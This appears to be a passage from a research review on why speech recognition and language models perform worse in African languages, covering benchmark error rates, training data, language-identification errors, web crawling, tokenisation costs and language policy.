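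The difference in speed comes mainly from how the models produce text. Both kinds first turn the sound into a long series of numbers. The faster kind uses CTC (connectionist temporal classification) to predict the characters for every moment of the recording at once. The slower kind has a decoder like an LLM's, which produces one token at a time, taking the earlier tokens into account. This helps it choose a likely spelling, but it can't start a token until it has finished the previous one.

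Muchai and colleagues ran everything on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on WAXAL and timed them on a single thread of an ordinary processor, which is closer to cheap hardware. The times below are for 30 seconds of Luganda speech, and the WERs are averages over the 19 languages.

| Fine-tuned model | Time | Memory | WER |
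|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Tiny | 2 seconds | 1.0 GB | 44.8% |
| Omnilingual 300M, CTC | 8 seconds | 3.2 GB | 35.0% |
| Omnilingual 300M, LLM decoder | 143 seconds | 10.5 GB | 31.5% |

The LLM decoder lowers WER by 3.5 points but takes almost 18 times as long. A nurse who dictated a half-minute note on a laptop would wait more than two minutes for the transcript. The test used a server processor, so a laptop or phone could be even slower. The small CTC model is the better choice for offline work.

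CTC models' errors are also less harmful than Whisper's. Native speakers who checked the output found that Whisper sometimes repeated itself. In one recording in Soga, a Ugandan language, it transcribed the beginning correctly and then wrote "emiti" more than a hundred times. Such loops affected 1.2% of Whisper-Tiny's transcripts and almost none of the CTC models'. The typical CTC error was a split word or a wrong consonant, which a reader can often correct.

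A service that farmers reach by an ordinary phone call runs on a server, so its limit is money. One A100 can keep up with about seven callers talking at once at an RTFx of 7.5, and over a hundred at 128. Muchai and colleagues processed one recording at a time, and a real service could probably improve both figures by processing several together.

### What another hour of speech buys

Fine-tuning is the usual way to improve on these results, and it mainly requires transcribed speech. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues at Makerere University in Uganda measured how much each increase in the amount of speech helps (*Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, 2025). They fine-tuned four pretrained models (XLS-R, MMS, W2v-BERT and a small version of Whisper) in 13 languages. They started with one hour of speech and went up to 400 hours for Swahili, testing on the same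 recordings each time. The table shows some of the WERs.

| Language and model | Speech | 1 hour | 10 hours | 50 hours | 100 hours | 200 hours | 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiXhosa, XLS-R | read | 54.7 | 11.4 | 8.5 | – | – | – |
| Swahili, XLS-R | read | 58.2 | 31.2 | 26.4 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Swahili, MMS | read | 24.8 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 21.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Luganda, XLS-R | read | 93.4 | 60.0 | 49.7 | 42.9 | 40.5 | – |
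| Luganda, Whisper | read | 98.9 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 24.9 | 20.5 | – |
| Akan, W2v-BERT | conversation | 45.6 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 | – | – |

In isiXhosa, increasing the training data from one hour to five lowered XLS-R's word error rate (WER) from 54.7% to 19.5%, or almost nine points for each extra hour. Between 20 and 50 hours, each extra hour lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. Swahili's WER was still falling at the largest amount of data tested, but the last 200 hours lowered it by less than five points.

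Extra training data helps some models much more than others. In Swahili, 399 extra hours lowered XLS-R's error rate by 47 points but MMS's by only four, because MMS's makers had already trained it on a lot of Swahili. MMS is therefore the better starting point for a team with one hour of Swahili, and XLS-R for a team with 200 hours. Across all 13 languages, the best model with one hour of data was either MMS or W2v-BERT, but with the largest amount available, each of the four models was best in at least two languages.

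The Luganda results are puzzling. The recordings are read speech, like those in isiXhosa, and 200 hours is plenty, yet XLS-R got 40.5% of the words wrong, while Whisper got 20.5% wrong. The character error rates are much closer, at 7.8% for XLS-R and 5.5% for Whisper, so XLS-R was getting most of the sounds right but misspelling the words or dividing them in the wrong places.

Adding written Luganda greatly reduced the word error rate (WER). Nahabwe and colleagues used about nine million words of Luganda text to build a simple language model, which scores how likely each sequence of up to five words is. When they used it to choose among XLS-R's possible transcripts, the WER with 200 hours of speech fell from 40.5% to 17.4%. W2v-BERT reached 21.9% with 50 hours of speech plus the text, compared with 39.8% with 200 hours and no text, so for Luganda, collecting text was a better use of effort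 than recording another 150 hours. The team ran Whisper without any added text, but its decoder already acts as a language model, which may be why it did so much better than XLS-R alone.

Adding a language model built from text can also increase errors. In Bemba, a Zambian language, a model built from under two million words raised XLS-R's word error rate with 100 hours of training speech from 42.5% to 58.5%. Nahabwe and colleagues think the written text was too unlike the recordings, which were conversations.

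The hours of training data needed also depend on speaking style. With 50 hours of read speech, nearly every model had an error rate below 10% in Afrikaans, isiXhosa and isiZulu. With 100 hours of conversational speech, error rates were still between 28% and 31% in Akan, from Ghana, and between 36% and 42% in Bemba. But the WAXAL results show that style and hours don't fully explain the differences between languages. Olufemi and colleagues reached 11.2% in Luganda with only 37 hours of people describing pictures, but 36.6% in Wolaytta with 197 hours collected in the same way. In Lingala, their best model reached 30.1% after fine-tuning on 72 hours of speech, slightly worse than the 29.5% MMS scored without fine-tuning.

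Omnilingual's makers say that speakers can add a new language by supplying a few transcribed recordings with the request, without further training. In 32 languages that Keren and colleagues had kept out of training, ten such examples gave an average CER of 14.4%, against 26.3% for the best model without examples. But when Olufemi and colleagues tried ten examples in seven WAXAL languages, the WER averaged 19.4 points higher than with a smaller model fine-tuned on each language. The method may be enough to make an archive searchable, but it doesn't remove the need for a corpus.

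### Reading aloud and ordinary speech

People who read aloud don't hesitate, interrupt each other or switch to French. One would expect recognisers to do better on read speech, and they usually do, but with plenty of exceptions. These are the WERs of the 7-billion-parameter Omnilingual model, without further training, in the six languages for which Olufemi and colleagues had both kinds of speech:

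| Language | Read (FLEURS) | Describing pictures (WAXAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 12.1 | 35.3 |
| Shona | 15.2 | 25.4 |
| Amharic | 15.9 | 34.1 |
| Luganda | 41.6 | 31.9 |
| Fula | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Oromo | 59.8 | 44.6 |

Meta trained on FLEURS, which may flatter the first column. The Oromo figure for read speech rests on only 41 recordings.

*AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) made a similar comparison in 14 languages, using an older collection of mostly read speech and a new one of interviews, podcasts and other unscripted talk. The error rate of Omnilingual's largest CTC model rose from 27.2% on the first to 32.2% on the second, while that of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 36.8% to 32.1%. Sahara-v2 had the best average on unscripted speech, 23.8%. It is a product of Intron Health, where all three authors work. They had also used their best model to pick out suspicious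 recordings, which they then listened to and removed if faulty, and this could have given Sahara a slight advantage.

In Kinyarwanda, Omnilingual's word error rate was 22.2% on the older collection and 10.4% on the unscripted one. Awobade and colleagues suspect that some models had trained on recordings similar or identical to those in the unscripted collection. This is plausible, because much of the unscripted speech comes from African Next Voices, which Meta used to train Omnilingual.

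A model can also do well on one corpus and badly on others. Nahabwe and colleagues reached an error rate of 8.5% for isiXhosa by training and testing on recordings from the same corpus. In the comparison by Awobade and colleagues, no model had an error rate below 26% on the older, mostly read isiXhosa collection or below 20% on the unscripted one.

Bambara, the most widely spoken language of Mali, shows how large this effect can be. In the Makerere experiment, MMS reached a WER of 19% with 20 hours of fine-tuning. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026) tested 37 other models on an hour of new material, and the lowest WER was 46.8%. The recording is of one man reading Mali's constitution in a studio, with no French and almost no background noise.

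Diallo and colleagues call this close to a best case, and for sound quality it is. But they acknowledge that the constitution's legal vocabulary may have made the test harder than an ordinary conversation, because most Bambara training data is simple everyday speech. The benchmark doesn't measure how well the models handle natural speech. It does show that a model's size doesn't make up for a lack of Bambara data. A local model with 114 million parameters had a WER of 48.3%, while Omnilingual's 7-billion-parameter LLM model had 62.6%. Every version of Whisper had a WER above 100%, and some produced text in Arabic script.

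Some of the Bambara errors are trivial. For example, one transcript split the compound *kiritigɛfanga* ("judicial power") in two. That passage had a character error rate of 5.9% but a word error rate of 85.7%.

### Who is speaking

An average can hide large differences between speakers. To measure them, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys (2026), in *AfriBED*, recorded students at the University of Zambia reading the same sentences in Bemba (80 speakers) or Nyanja (127), so that any difference in scores would come from the voices or the recordings, not the words. They tested four fine-tuned models. The figures here are CERs for one of them, a large version of SSA-HuBERT, which was pretrained on African speech.

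| Speakers | Bemba | Nyanja |
|---|---|---|
| Native men | 15.5 | 24.9 |
| Native women | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| Non-native men | 18.3 | 54.6 |
| Non-native women | 19.9 | 39.7 |

All four models did worse with non-native speakers in both languages, and the gap was very large in Nyanja. Sikasote and colleagues also report that the models were biased against men in Nyanja, with a gap of eight points. But the models scored almost the same on native men and women, and the whole difference comes from the non-native men.

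It isn't clear why they did so badly. Sikasote and colleagues suggest background noise, noting that the Nyanja recordings contain about 1.5 hours without speech and the Bemba recordings 45 minutes. But the Nyanja set is twice as long, so the share is about 8% in both. The length of the non-native men's recordings may be a better clue. They average 13 seconds, compared with about 10 for the other three Nyanja groups, so these men may have read more haltingly or left long pauses.

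All the speakers were students, most of them aged 18 to 25, so the results don't cover older people. But the gap between native and non-native speakers is a concern for Swahili, because most of its speakers learned it as a second language.

### English with an African accent

Speakers of African languages still face high error rates when they switch to English. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 systems on English spoken with more than a hundred African accents. Whisper-large-v3 gets 2.0% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks, but it got 26.5% wrong on read African-accented English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 25.9% wrong on Nigerian English, about the same as the 26.9% that the newer Gemini 3 Flash got wrong on unscripted Hausa.

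The accent isn't the only cause. On a set of spontaneous conversations, also with African accents, Whisper's WER was 13.5% and that of NVIDIA's small Parakeet model was 11.2%. The read material is harder, although reading is normally easier, and a likely reason is that much of it is clinical text. The words that matter most are often the ones that the systems get wrong:

| System | Doctor–patient talk | African names | Numbers | Voice commands |
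|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 31.8 | 73.1 | 18.1 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 30.8 | 67.4 | 17.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 36.9 |
| Intron Sahara V2 | 18.1 | 12.4 | 4.3 | 7.9 |

Sahara's results suggest that a system can learn African names if its makers train it on them. Intron also ran this test and built most of the datasets, so an outside check would be useful. Its scores by country are unreliable, since five of the seven are identical to its scores for particular tasks. The other systems date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may do better.

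### A farmer's question and a nurse's note

According to Diallo and colleagues, a voice assistant usually needs a WER below 15%, and a transcription service needs one below 10%. In the unscripted speech that Awobade and colleagues tested, the best model got below 10% in two of 14 languages, Swahili and Kinyarwanda, and below 15% in one more, Tswana. Even these three may be less ready than their scores suggest, because of the overlap with training data.

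On recordings about agriculture, the average word error rate (WER) ranged from 16% for Sahara to 43% for the smallest Omnilingual model. At these rates, a farmer's ten-word question would contain roughly two to four errors. If errors occurred at random, even the best system would get all ten words right only about one time in six, since $(1 - 0.16)^{10} \approx 0.17$. These figures are rough, because Gemini assigned the topic labels and fewer than half of the labels that people checked were correct.

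Whether the errors matter depends on the service. If it only has to choose among recorded messages about maize, cassava and goats, it needs to recognize only one word, and it can ask the farmer to confirm. If it passes the transcript to a chatbot that writes its own advice, a mistake in the name of a pest can produce a fluent answer to the wrong question. The chatbot also makes its own errors in the language.

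WER doesn't show that many mistakes are near misses. Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, broke each sound down into features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate. In Yoruba, the WER was 78.8% and the CER was 30.5%, but only 15.1% of the features were wrong. A person could probably understand much of that transcript, but software that looks up words might not. Tones were among the hardest features, and they change meaning in Yoruba. Olufemi and colleagues give the example of *igba*, "two hundred", *igbá*, "calabash", and *ìgbà*, "time".

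Clinics can tolerate fewer transcription errors. The best result for doctor–patient talk in English was a word error rate of 18.1%, which would mean about 36 errors in a 200-word note. A nurse could correct them against the recording, but Diallo and colleagues warn that at the error rates they found for Bambara, correcting a transcript may take longer than typing it from scratch. Olufemi and colleagues consider their own models too inaccurate for healthcare without further validation.

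Misrecognized doses are a particular worry. Sahara's word error rate was 20.3% on African-language sentences that contain a number. This rate counts every word in the sentence, so it doesn't show how often the number itself was wrong. A clinic would have to measure that separately before using such a system for prescriptions.

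## Why are the tools worse?

The best-supported reason is that developers have far less text and recorded speech to work with. Some of the missing text was never written, some exists only on paper, and some is online but labelled as the wrong language. Other problems, such as how models split words, make African languages more expensive to use and may make the answers worse.

Developers take much of the text for LLMs from Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. According to Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026), 0.057% of those pages are in African languages. Azime and colleagues found that African languages made up less than 0.5% of FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection of web text. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because FineWeb-2 leaves out English and Azime and colleagues' count includes Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic.

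The Data Science for Social Impact laboratory at the University of Pretoria runs AfirkaLLM, a project to build models for 40 African languages. The lab combined the largest open text collections, including FineWeb-2, WURA, MADLAD-400 and Wikipedia. From 26.6 million documents, it removed about 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates. The remaining 16.5 million documents contain 18.6 billion tokens in 256 languages, less than 1% of the trillions of tokens used to train general-purpose models.

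About half of the collection is in Afrikaans or Swahili, and the five largest languages supply two thirds of it. The 173 smallest each have fewer than a million tokens, about 107,000 on average, and together make up only 0.1% of the collection. Of these, 86 have fewer than 10,000 tokens, perhaps as much text as one long magazine article. Nearly 1,900 of Africa's 2,144 languages have no text in the collection.

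Marivate describes large amounts of African-language material held in physical archives or in digital formats that nobody can easily use. Marivate borrows the term "language data flaring" for this waste, after the gas that oil companies burn off at the well. Scanning this material would help, but probably most for languages that have long had newspapers and publishers, which often have more text available already.

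### Pages under the wrong label

A web page reaches a training corpus in several steps. A crawler downloads it, and a program strips out the menus and code. Language-identification software then labels the remaining text. A developer who wants Hausa takes the pages labelled Hausa and removes duplicates and junk. If the software has labelled a Hausa page as Arabic, this developer never sees it, and it becomes noise in the data of whoever is collecting Arabic.

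Data Science for Social Impact argues that much of the African text that seems to be missing from Common Crawl is there but mislabelled. Common Crawl labels its pages with CLD2, a program that covers about 160 languages, 28 of them African. A page in any other African language gets a wrong label or none, so the 0.057% figure is probably an undercount.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tests language-labelling software on real web text. More than 80 volunteers read web pages and highlighted the parts in languages they spoke, producing 373,230 lines in 109 languages and dialects from around the world. The table gives average F1 scores for three of the eight programs tested.

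| Program | Languages in the test that it covers | Score on those languages | Score on all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

CLD2 does fairly well on the languages it covers, so its main fault is that it leaves languages out. GlotLID covers far more languages but makes more mistakes, although it scored 96.5 on the languages it covers in FLORES+, a set of clean, professionally translated sentences.

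Data Science for Social Impact says that the biggest general AI models score about 24 points lower on CommonLID than specialised tools. This gap seems to come from GlotLID's score of 90.6 and GPT-5's 66.6 on African languages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues got those scores from a sample that pooled six test sets, including Bible translations of the kind GlotLID was trained on. The comparison is a good reason not to use a chatbot for this job, but Common Crawl doesn't use GPT-5 to label pages, so the gap doesn't show how much African text is hidden in the archive.

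CommonLID can't show that either. The volunteers looked only at pages that existing software had picked out as likely to be in their language, because finding a language such as isiZulu in a random sample of the web would have taken too long. Pages that every program missed therefore had almost no chance of entering the test, which makes the scores too high. The test also covers African languages very unevenly, with 16,455 lines of Hausa, 168 of Igbo, four of isiZulu and two of Nigerian Pidgin.

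Wrong labels also let foreign text into African corpora. GlotLID labelled an Uzbek line about birthday text messages as Hausa, and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho. Such errors can be rare and still ruin a small corpus. The share of pages labelled as a language that are really in it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,s}{r\,s + f\,(1-s)}$$

where *s* is the language's true share of the web, *r* is the share of its pages that the software catches, and *f* is the share of all other pages that it wrongly gives the same label. In a comparison on African languages, GlotLID's *f* averaged 0.02%. Take a language with ten pages in every million, and suppose that the software catches all ten. It also mislabels about 200 others, so fewer than one in twenty of the pages labelled as that language are real. For comparison, if 28 languages shared 0.057% of the web equally, each would have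 about 20 pages in a million.

The Pretoria lab deals with this by requiring two programs, AfroLID and GlotLID, to agree. It applied the rule to a shortlist of 892,000 pages from a recent crawl and kept 109,062. Either most of the shortlist wasn't in African languages or the rule removed a lot of good text, and AfroLID's low score on CommonLID makes some loss very likely. Native speakers could settle the question by reading a few hundred of the rejected pages.

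The 109,062 pages are less than 1% of the lab's 16.5 million documents. The full benefit of better labels could be larger, because some of the older collections may already contain text recovered that way. But so far the evidence shows that labelling software makes many mistakes, not that those mistakes account for most of the missing text.

### What the seeding campaign can prove

Text can also be missing because the crawler never found it. Common Crawl's *Turning 30,000 Arabic Domains Into a Better Crawl* (2026) explains that a crawl starts from a list of known web domains, called seeds, and explores outwards from them. A Luganda news site that no known site links to may be missed for years.

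The Pretoria lab therefore asked speakers for web addresses, and 85 contributors in 19 countries compiled 700 seed addresses in 34 languages. In late 2025, Common Crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains, which the lab describes as a 38-fold expansion in African domains. The archive gained 343,000 African-language pages, and their share reached a record high. Compared with the previous crawl, the number of pages rose by 279% in Setswana, 259% in Sango (a language of the Central African Republic) and 160% in Luganda.

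This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the crawler had been missing text. Most of the newly found Setswana pages must already have been online, because people don't write nearly three times the existing number of pages between one crawl and the next.

It is weaker evidence that the 700 addresses caused the whole jump. Common Crawl had been running its own appeal since October 2024, and its *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed over 4,700 non-English addresses by September 2025. Any of these that led to African sites would also have raised the count. Crawls also vary, and a language with few pages can show a huge percentage change when the crawler finds one large site. The lab's chart shows only three languages that grew a lot and omits those that didn't.

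A stronger test would compare languages that received seeds with similar ones that didn't, over several crawls before and after the campaign. Common Crawl labels only 28 African languages, however, so the test would miss at least six of the 34 in the campaign. Tracing which pages the crawler reached from each seed would be even more convincing.

Even on the most generous reading, African-language text grew by only 343,000 pages, about 1% of the 28.75 million downloaded. African websites are probably mostly in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, and seeds can't change the language a site is written in.

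### Scripture, broadcasters and machine translation

Much of the text that developers do find is narrow. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues write that the main training text is religious for most of the languages in the programs with the widest coverage. A program trained on a Fongbe Bible works best on pages that resemble a Bible, and earlier researchers found that GlotLID favours religious text when it sorts web pages. A developer who uses GlotLID ends up with an even more religious corpus, and the bias carries over to any new labelling program trained on that corpus.

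The problem is much worse in small languages. In the catalogue that Adjovi and colleagues compiled, religious sites supply about four fifths of the Fongbe words but under 3% of the Hausa words. The Hausa text has a different bias, because about half a million of its words come from foreign broadcasters with public or state funding (the BBC, Voice of America, Deutsche Welle and China Radio International). A model trained on those words will handle a report about a summit better than an everyday argument about food prices.

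Marivate traces this to 2014–2018, when researchers used whatever text they could easily get, often religious translations or government proceedings. The Dendi translation system, which did passably on scripture but failed on COVID-19 questions, shows how bad the results can be. But that was a tiny system from 2020. Nobody has measured how much of a large current model's gap in African languages would disappear if the same amount of text were more varied.

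Machine-translated pages are a further risk. A website owner can add a Hausa version with a free translation tool, and a model trained on the result learns the tool's mistakes. Software that labels pages by language doesn't catch this, because it labels bad Hausa as Hausa. Adjovi and colleagues didn't check their catalogue for machine translation, so they can't say how much of it there is or whether it is a minor problem or a major reason the tools are worse.

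Researchers have known about poor corpora for some time. In 2022, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues published an audit of web-crawled datasets in many languages. They found that the automatic labels in many large datasets were wrong and, as Ortiz Suarez and colleagues summarise it, that this harmed the models trained on them. The audit covers only the datasets of its time, and newer ones are often better documented. The Pretoria lab, for instance, records the source and licence of every document. However, the scores on CommonLID show that the underlying difficulty remains.

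### Is a lack of data the whole cause?

Azime and colleagues tested the data explanation directly. They ranked 14 African languages by how much text each has in FineWeb-2 relative to English, and again by how well GPT-4o performs in each relative to English. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between a language's two ranks and $n$ is the number of languages. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the best scores, while Wolof was near the bottom on both.

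Azime and colleagues urge caution because the sample has only 14 languages. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.64 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.9. A language with a lot of text also usually has newspapers, schools that teach it and professional translators, who improve the test questions. Even with a larger sample, the correlation couldn't separate the effect of text from the effects of these other resources.

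In experiments, more data has improved the tools. Extra African text improved the translations of Yu and colleagues' models, and extra hours of speech reduced recognition errors in the Makerere study. Both teams added data while keeping the language the same, so differences between languages can't explain the gains.

Data isn't the only thing that matters, though. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on AfriMMLU, the exam questions that Grimbly also used. DeepSeek V3 scored 88.4% in English and averaged 54.0% in 16 African languages, a gap of 34 points. DeepSeek R1 scored 90.0% and 67.1%, a gap of 23 points. The two share a base model and a tokenizer, but R1 works through a problem step by step before it answers. R1's makers are unlikely to have added much African text, so the difference probably comes from better use of what the model had already learned.

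That is encouraging for languages with a moderate amount of text, but reasoning can't give a model the meaning of a Chokwe word that hardly ever appears in its training data.

### What extra tokens cost

Tokenisation is the other technical explanation. Somide has measured its effect on price and on the amount of text that fits into a model. Suppose that a customer sends a bank's chatbot 1,000 words and gets 1,000 words back. The price is

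$$\text{price} = 1000 \times F \times (p_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}})$$

where *F* is the number of tokens per word, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token that the model reads and a token that it writes. Somide used GPT-5's tokenizer and prices of $2.50 and $10 per million tokens. The last column of the table gives the number of words that fit into 128,000 tokens, a common limit on how much a model can take into account at once.

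| Language | Tokens per word | Price of the exchange | Words that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1.5 cents | 105,108 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 2.8 cents | 56,680 |
| isiZulu | 2.75 | 3.4 cents | 46,565 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 11.2 cents | 14,272 |

Yoruba needs nearly twice as many tokens per word as English, so each word costs nearly twice as much to process and the model can handle only a little over half as many words at once. At a million such exchanges a month, the bank would pay about $183,000 a year in English and $339,000 in Yoruba. The answer also takes almost twice as long to appear, because the model generates one token at a time. In Amharic, the chatbot could process only about an eighth as many words of a conversation as in English.

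The exchange rate has also raised costs in Nigeria. Companies charge for these models in dollars, and the price of a dollar rose from about 900 naira in January 2024 to 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian bank would have paid 51% more in naira for the same English conversations.

The formula assumes 1,000 words in every language, so it overstates the cost for languages with long words. If an isiZulu speaker could say in 700 words what takes 1,000 in English, the isiZulu exchange would cost 1.6 times as much as the English one, not 2.3 times. For a language that needs more words than English, the table understates the cost.

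The result for Amharic comes mainly from its script, and the word count can't account for it. The clearest evidence comes from Bambara, which people write in two scripts. Bambara needs 1.98 times as many tokens per word as English when written in the Latin alphabet, and 8.92 times as many when written in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and related languages. A tokenizer whose vocabulary contains few pieces of a script breaks text in that script into fragments, sometimes smaller than a single letter.

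Model makers can fix much of this. With the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 4, Amharic needs 2.47 times as many tokens per word as English, instead of 7.36. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 to about 200,000 tokens and trained on far more multilingual text. The average ratio for Amharic and Tigrinya fell from 9.3 to 3.2. N'Ko benefited from neither change. Gemma 4 is slightly worse than GPT-5 for African languages written in the Latin alphabet, so no tokenizer is best for the whole continent.

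Prices also differ far more between models than between most languages. By Somide's figures, the bank would pay $41,600 a year for Yoruba on Gemma 4, less than a quarter of what it would pay for English on GPT-5. A developer who is free to choose a model can often save more than the token penalty adds.

### Do extra tokens make the answers worse?

The evidence conflicts on whether needing more tokens per word makes models less accurate in a language. Lundin and colleagues compared tokens per word with accuracy for ten models in five subjects. In all 50 comparisons, languages that needed more tokens had lower scores. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 comparisons, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with accuracy 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower.

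Across 15 African languages, Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the token penalty and GPT-4o's average score. The model scored 59.3 in Amharic, which needs 7.4 times as many tokens per word as English, but only 37.0 in Wolof, which needs 1.5 times as many.

The two results differ less than they appear to. Lundin and colleagues also included GPT-4o among their ten models, and none of its five comparisons was significant after the correction. Nine of the 12 significant comparisons come from three fairly small models, Phi-4, Pixtral 12B and Qwen2.5 32B. Fragmented words may harm weaker models' performance more, or those models may have been trained on less text in the languages whose words fragment most.

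Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations, since a language with little training text also gets fewer whole words in the tokenizer's vocabulary. Their statistics imply 17 languages in each comparison, one more than the 16 African languages. If the extra language is English, which has few tokens per word and high scores, it would have tilted every fitted line in the same direction.

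Azime and colleagues suspect that tokenisation causes Amharic's poor scores in translation, where the model has to produce those fragments in the right order. This is plausible and would fit with Amharic's good scores in text classification. Testing it would require training two models on the same text with different tokenisers. Tokenisation has been shown to raise prices, but without such a test it remains only a possible cause of worse answers.

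Twice as many tokens make training roughly twice as expensive. Developers cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, and a model compares tokens only within each piece, so doubling the tokens doubles the number of pieces. Lundin and colleagues instead say that training becomes four times as expensive, on the grounds that a model compares each token with every other.

### More than one way to write a language

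Inconsistent spelling leaves small corpora with even fewer examples of each written form. Fongbe uses accents to mark tone, but Adjovi and colleagues found that some corpora keep the accents and others strip them out. A developer who merges the two kinds gets two spellings of the same word, with the examples split between them. Stripping all the accents would make the spelling uniform, but it would also merge words that differ only in tone.

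Tone marks don't have to raise the number of tokens a model needs by much. Yoruba, which has many of them, takes only 1.36 times as many tokens per word as English with the tokenizer of BLOOM, an older multilingual model, but 2.55 times as many with an old OpenAI tokenizer.

Several of these problems combine in Senegal. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* (Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on the country's six main national languages. All six have official spelling rules, but few speakers follow them, and social media posts are so inconsistent that they are hard to analyse with software. City dwellers mix French into their Wolof. Pulaar has several dialects and no fully agreed spelling across borders. Joola speakers use their language on local radio but seldom write it.

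Four of the six are also written in a second alphabet. People who went to Quranic school and can't read French often write in Ajami, which is based on Arabic script. Most digital text is in the Latin alphabet, so a Wolof chatbot trained on web text would be useless to someone who reads only Ajami. Software can convert one script into the other, but the broadest collection of paired texts that Mbaye and colleagues found has fewer than 70 rows for any Senegalese language.

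Developers have to choose whether to separate a language's dialects or combine them. The Pretoria lab keeps Nigerian and Ghanaian varieties of a language apart, which respects how people speak but leaves less text for each variety. It is unclear how much these problems reduce accuracy, because researchers have described them in much more detail than they have measured them.

### Too few people to check

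Spelling, labels and translations all need people who know the language well. According to *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (2025), publications on African language technology quadrupled in five years. Marivate argues that the supply of qualified annotators hasn't kept up. Early projects sometimes had a single annotator per language. Much of the work has been unpaid or badly paid, and the same small group of multilingual academics often does it.

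CommonLID was well organised but still struggled to find enough annotators. They were unpaid, though those who completed at least 100 documents were offered co-authorship. For many languages the organisers couldn't find more than one volunteer, and only 12.9% of the lines had a second reader. The second readers mostly agreed with the first, though recognising a language is one of the easier tasks. After Ortiz Suarez and colleagues set aside leftover English such as "Post a Comment", only 2.3% of the lines with two or more readers had conflicting labels, mostly between varieties of Arabic.

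Even when people volunteer to label documents, there may be too few in their language. This happened at some of the project's online events, where volunteers had hardly any to label.

Marivate works in the field and writes partly from experience, so the paper offers informed testimony more than measurement. No one has shown how much better a model would be with twice as many annotators. The effect on tests is easier to see, since errors that careful readers could have caught in the Yoruba part of FLORES-200 distorted every comparison that used it.

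### Computers and customers

Lundin and colleagues put the cost of building a model at about $1 million for a small or medium-sized one and $100 million for one of the largest. African universities can't afford that. But Vambo's MORENA cost about $40,000 in computing, and adapting an existing model can cost less than building one from scratch.

For most African languages, a shortage of text would limit training long before a shortage of money did. When a language has only 100,000 tokens of text, even a modest computer can process all of it quickly. Lack of computing power therefore matters mainly for the few dozen languages with enough text to train on.

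Weak commercial demand is a common and sensible explanation. A company earns less from a customer with little money, and may use more tokens on each answer. Hausa has more speakers than Afrikaans but not more text, so the number of speakers isn't the only factor. Afrikaans speakers are richer on average, and Afrikaans was also an official language of South Africa throughout apartheid, with its own schools, universities and press. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether money or state support made the difference, and companies rarely publish the sales forecasts that would help.

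### Schools that teach in French

Weak state support has a long history in Senegal. More than 80% of people there speak Wolof, and it dominates daily life and election campaigns. A presidential decree recognised it and five other languages as national languages in 1971, but French remained the language of administration and schooling. Experimental classes from 1977 to 1979 and recommendations in 1981 and 1984 came to nothing. Mbaye and colleagues blame a lack of political will, money and planning.

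Generations of Wolof speakers learned to read and write only in French. They spell Wolof by ear and use French for formal writing, such as contracts and company websites. So although Wolof has millions of fluent speakers, it has little published text and, in practice, no common spelling.

A bilingual teaching programme in six national languages now covers 7,325 of Senegal's 11,181 elementary schools, or about two thirds. It still lacks textbooks and trained teachers, and it stops at the end of elementary school. Its pupils are years away from writing in Wolof at work, so the programme won't produce much text for today's models.

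The same explanation fits Swahili and Amharic, which governments have long used in schools and offices and which have more text than most African languages. These few cases can't prove it, though, because both languages already had many speakers and a written tradition before modern governments adopted them.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The table lists the causes by strength of evidence, strongest first. Data governance here means the rules and agreements on who collects language data, who may use it and who gets paid.

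| Cause | Best evidence | What data governance could change |
|---|---|---|
| Too little text and speech | Experiments that add data and test again | Open archives, fund new recordings |
| Poor tokenizers | Exact counts for price, conflicting results for accuracy | Very little, since model makers choose them |
| Wrong language labels | Tests against human readers, but no count of lost pages | Share test sets and lists of websites |
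| Narrow or faulty text | Individual failures such as Dendi | Require records of source and quality |
| Too few annotators | Reports from the field, tests with one reader per line | Set pay, credit and time for checking |
| Spelling, scripts and dialects | Detailed descriptions, few measured losses | Record the script, dialect and spelling |
| School and state policy | The history of a few countries | Almost nothing directly |
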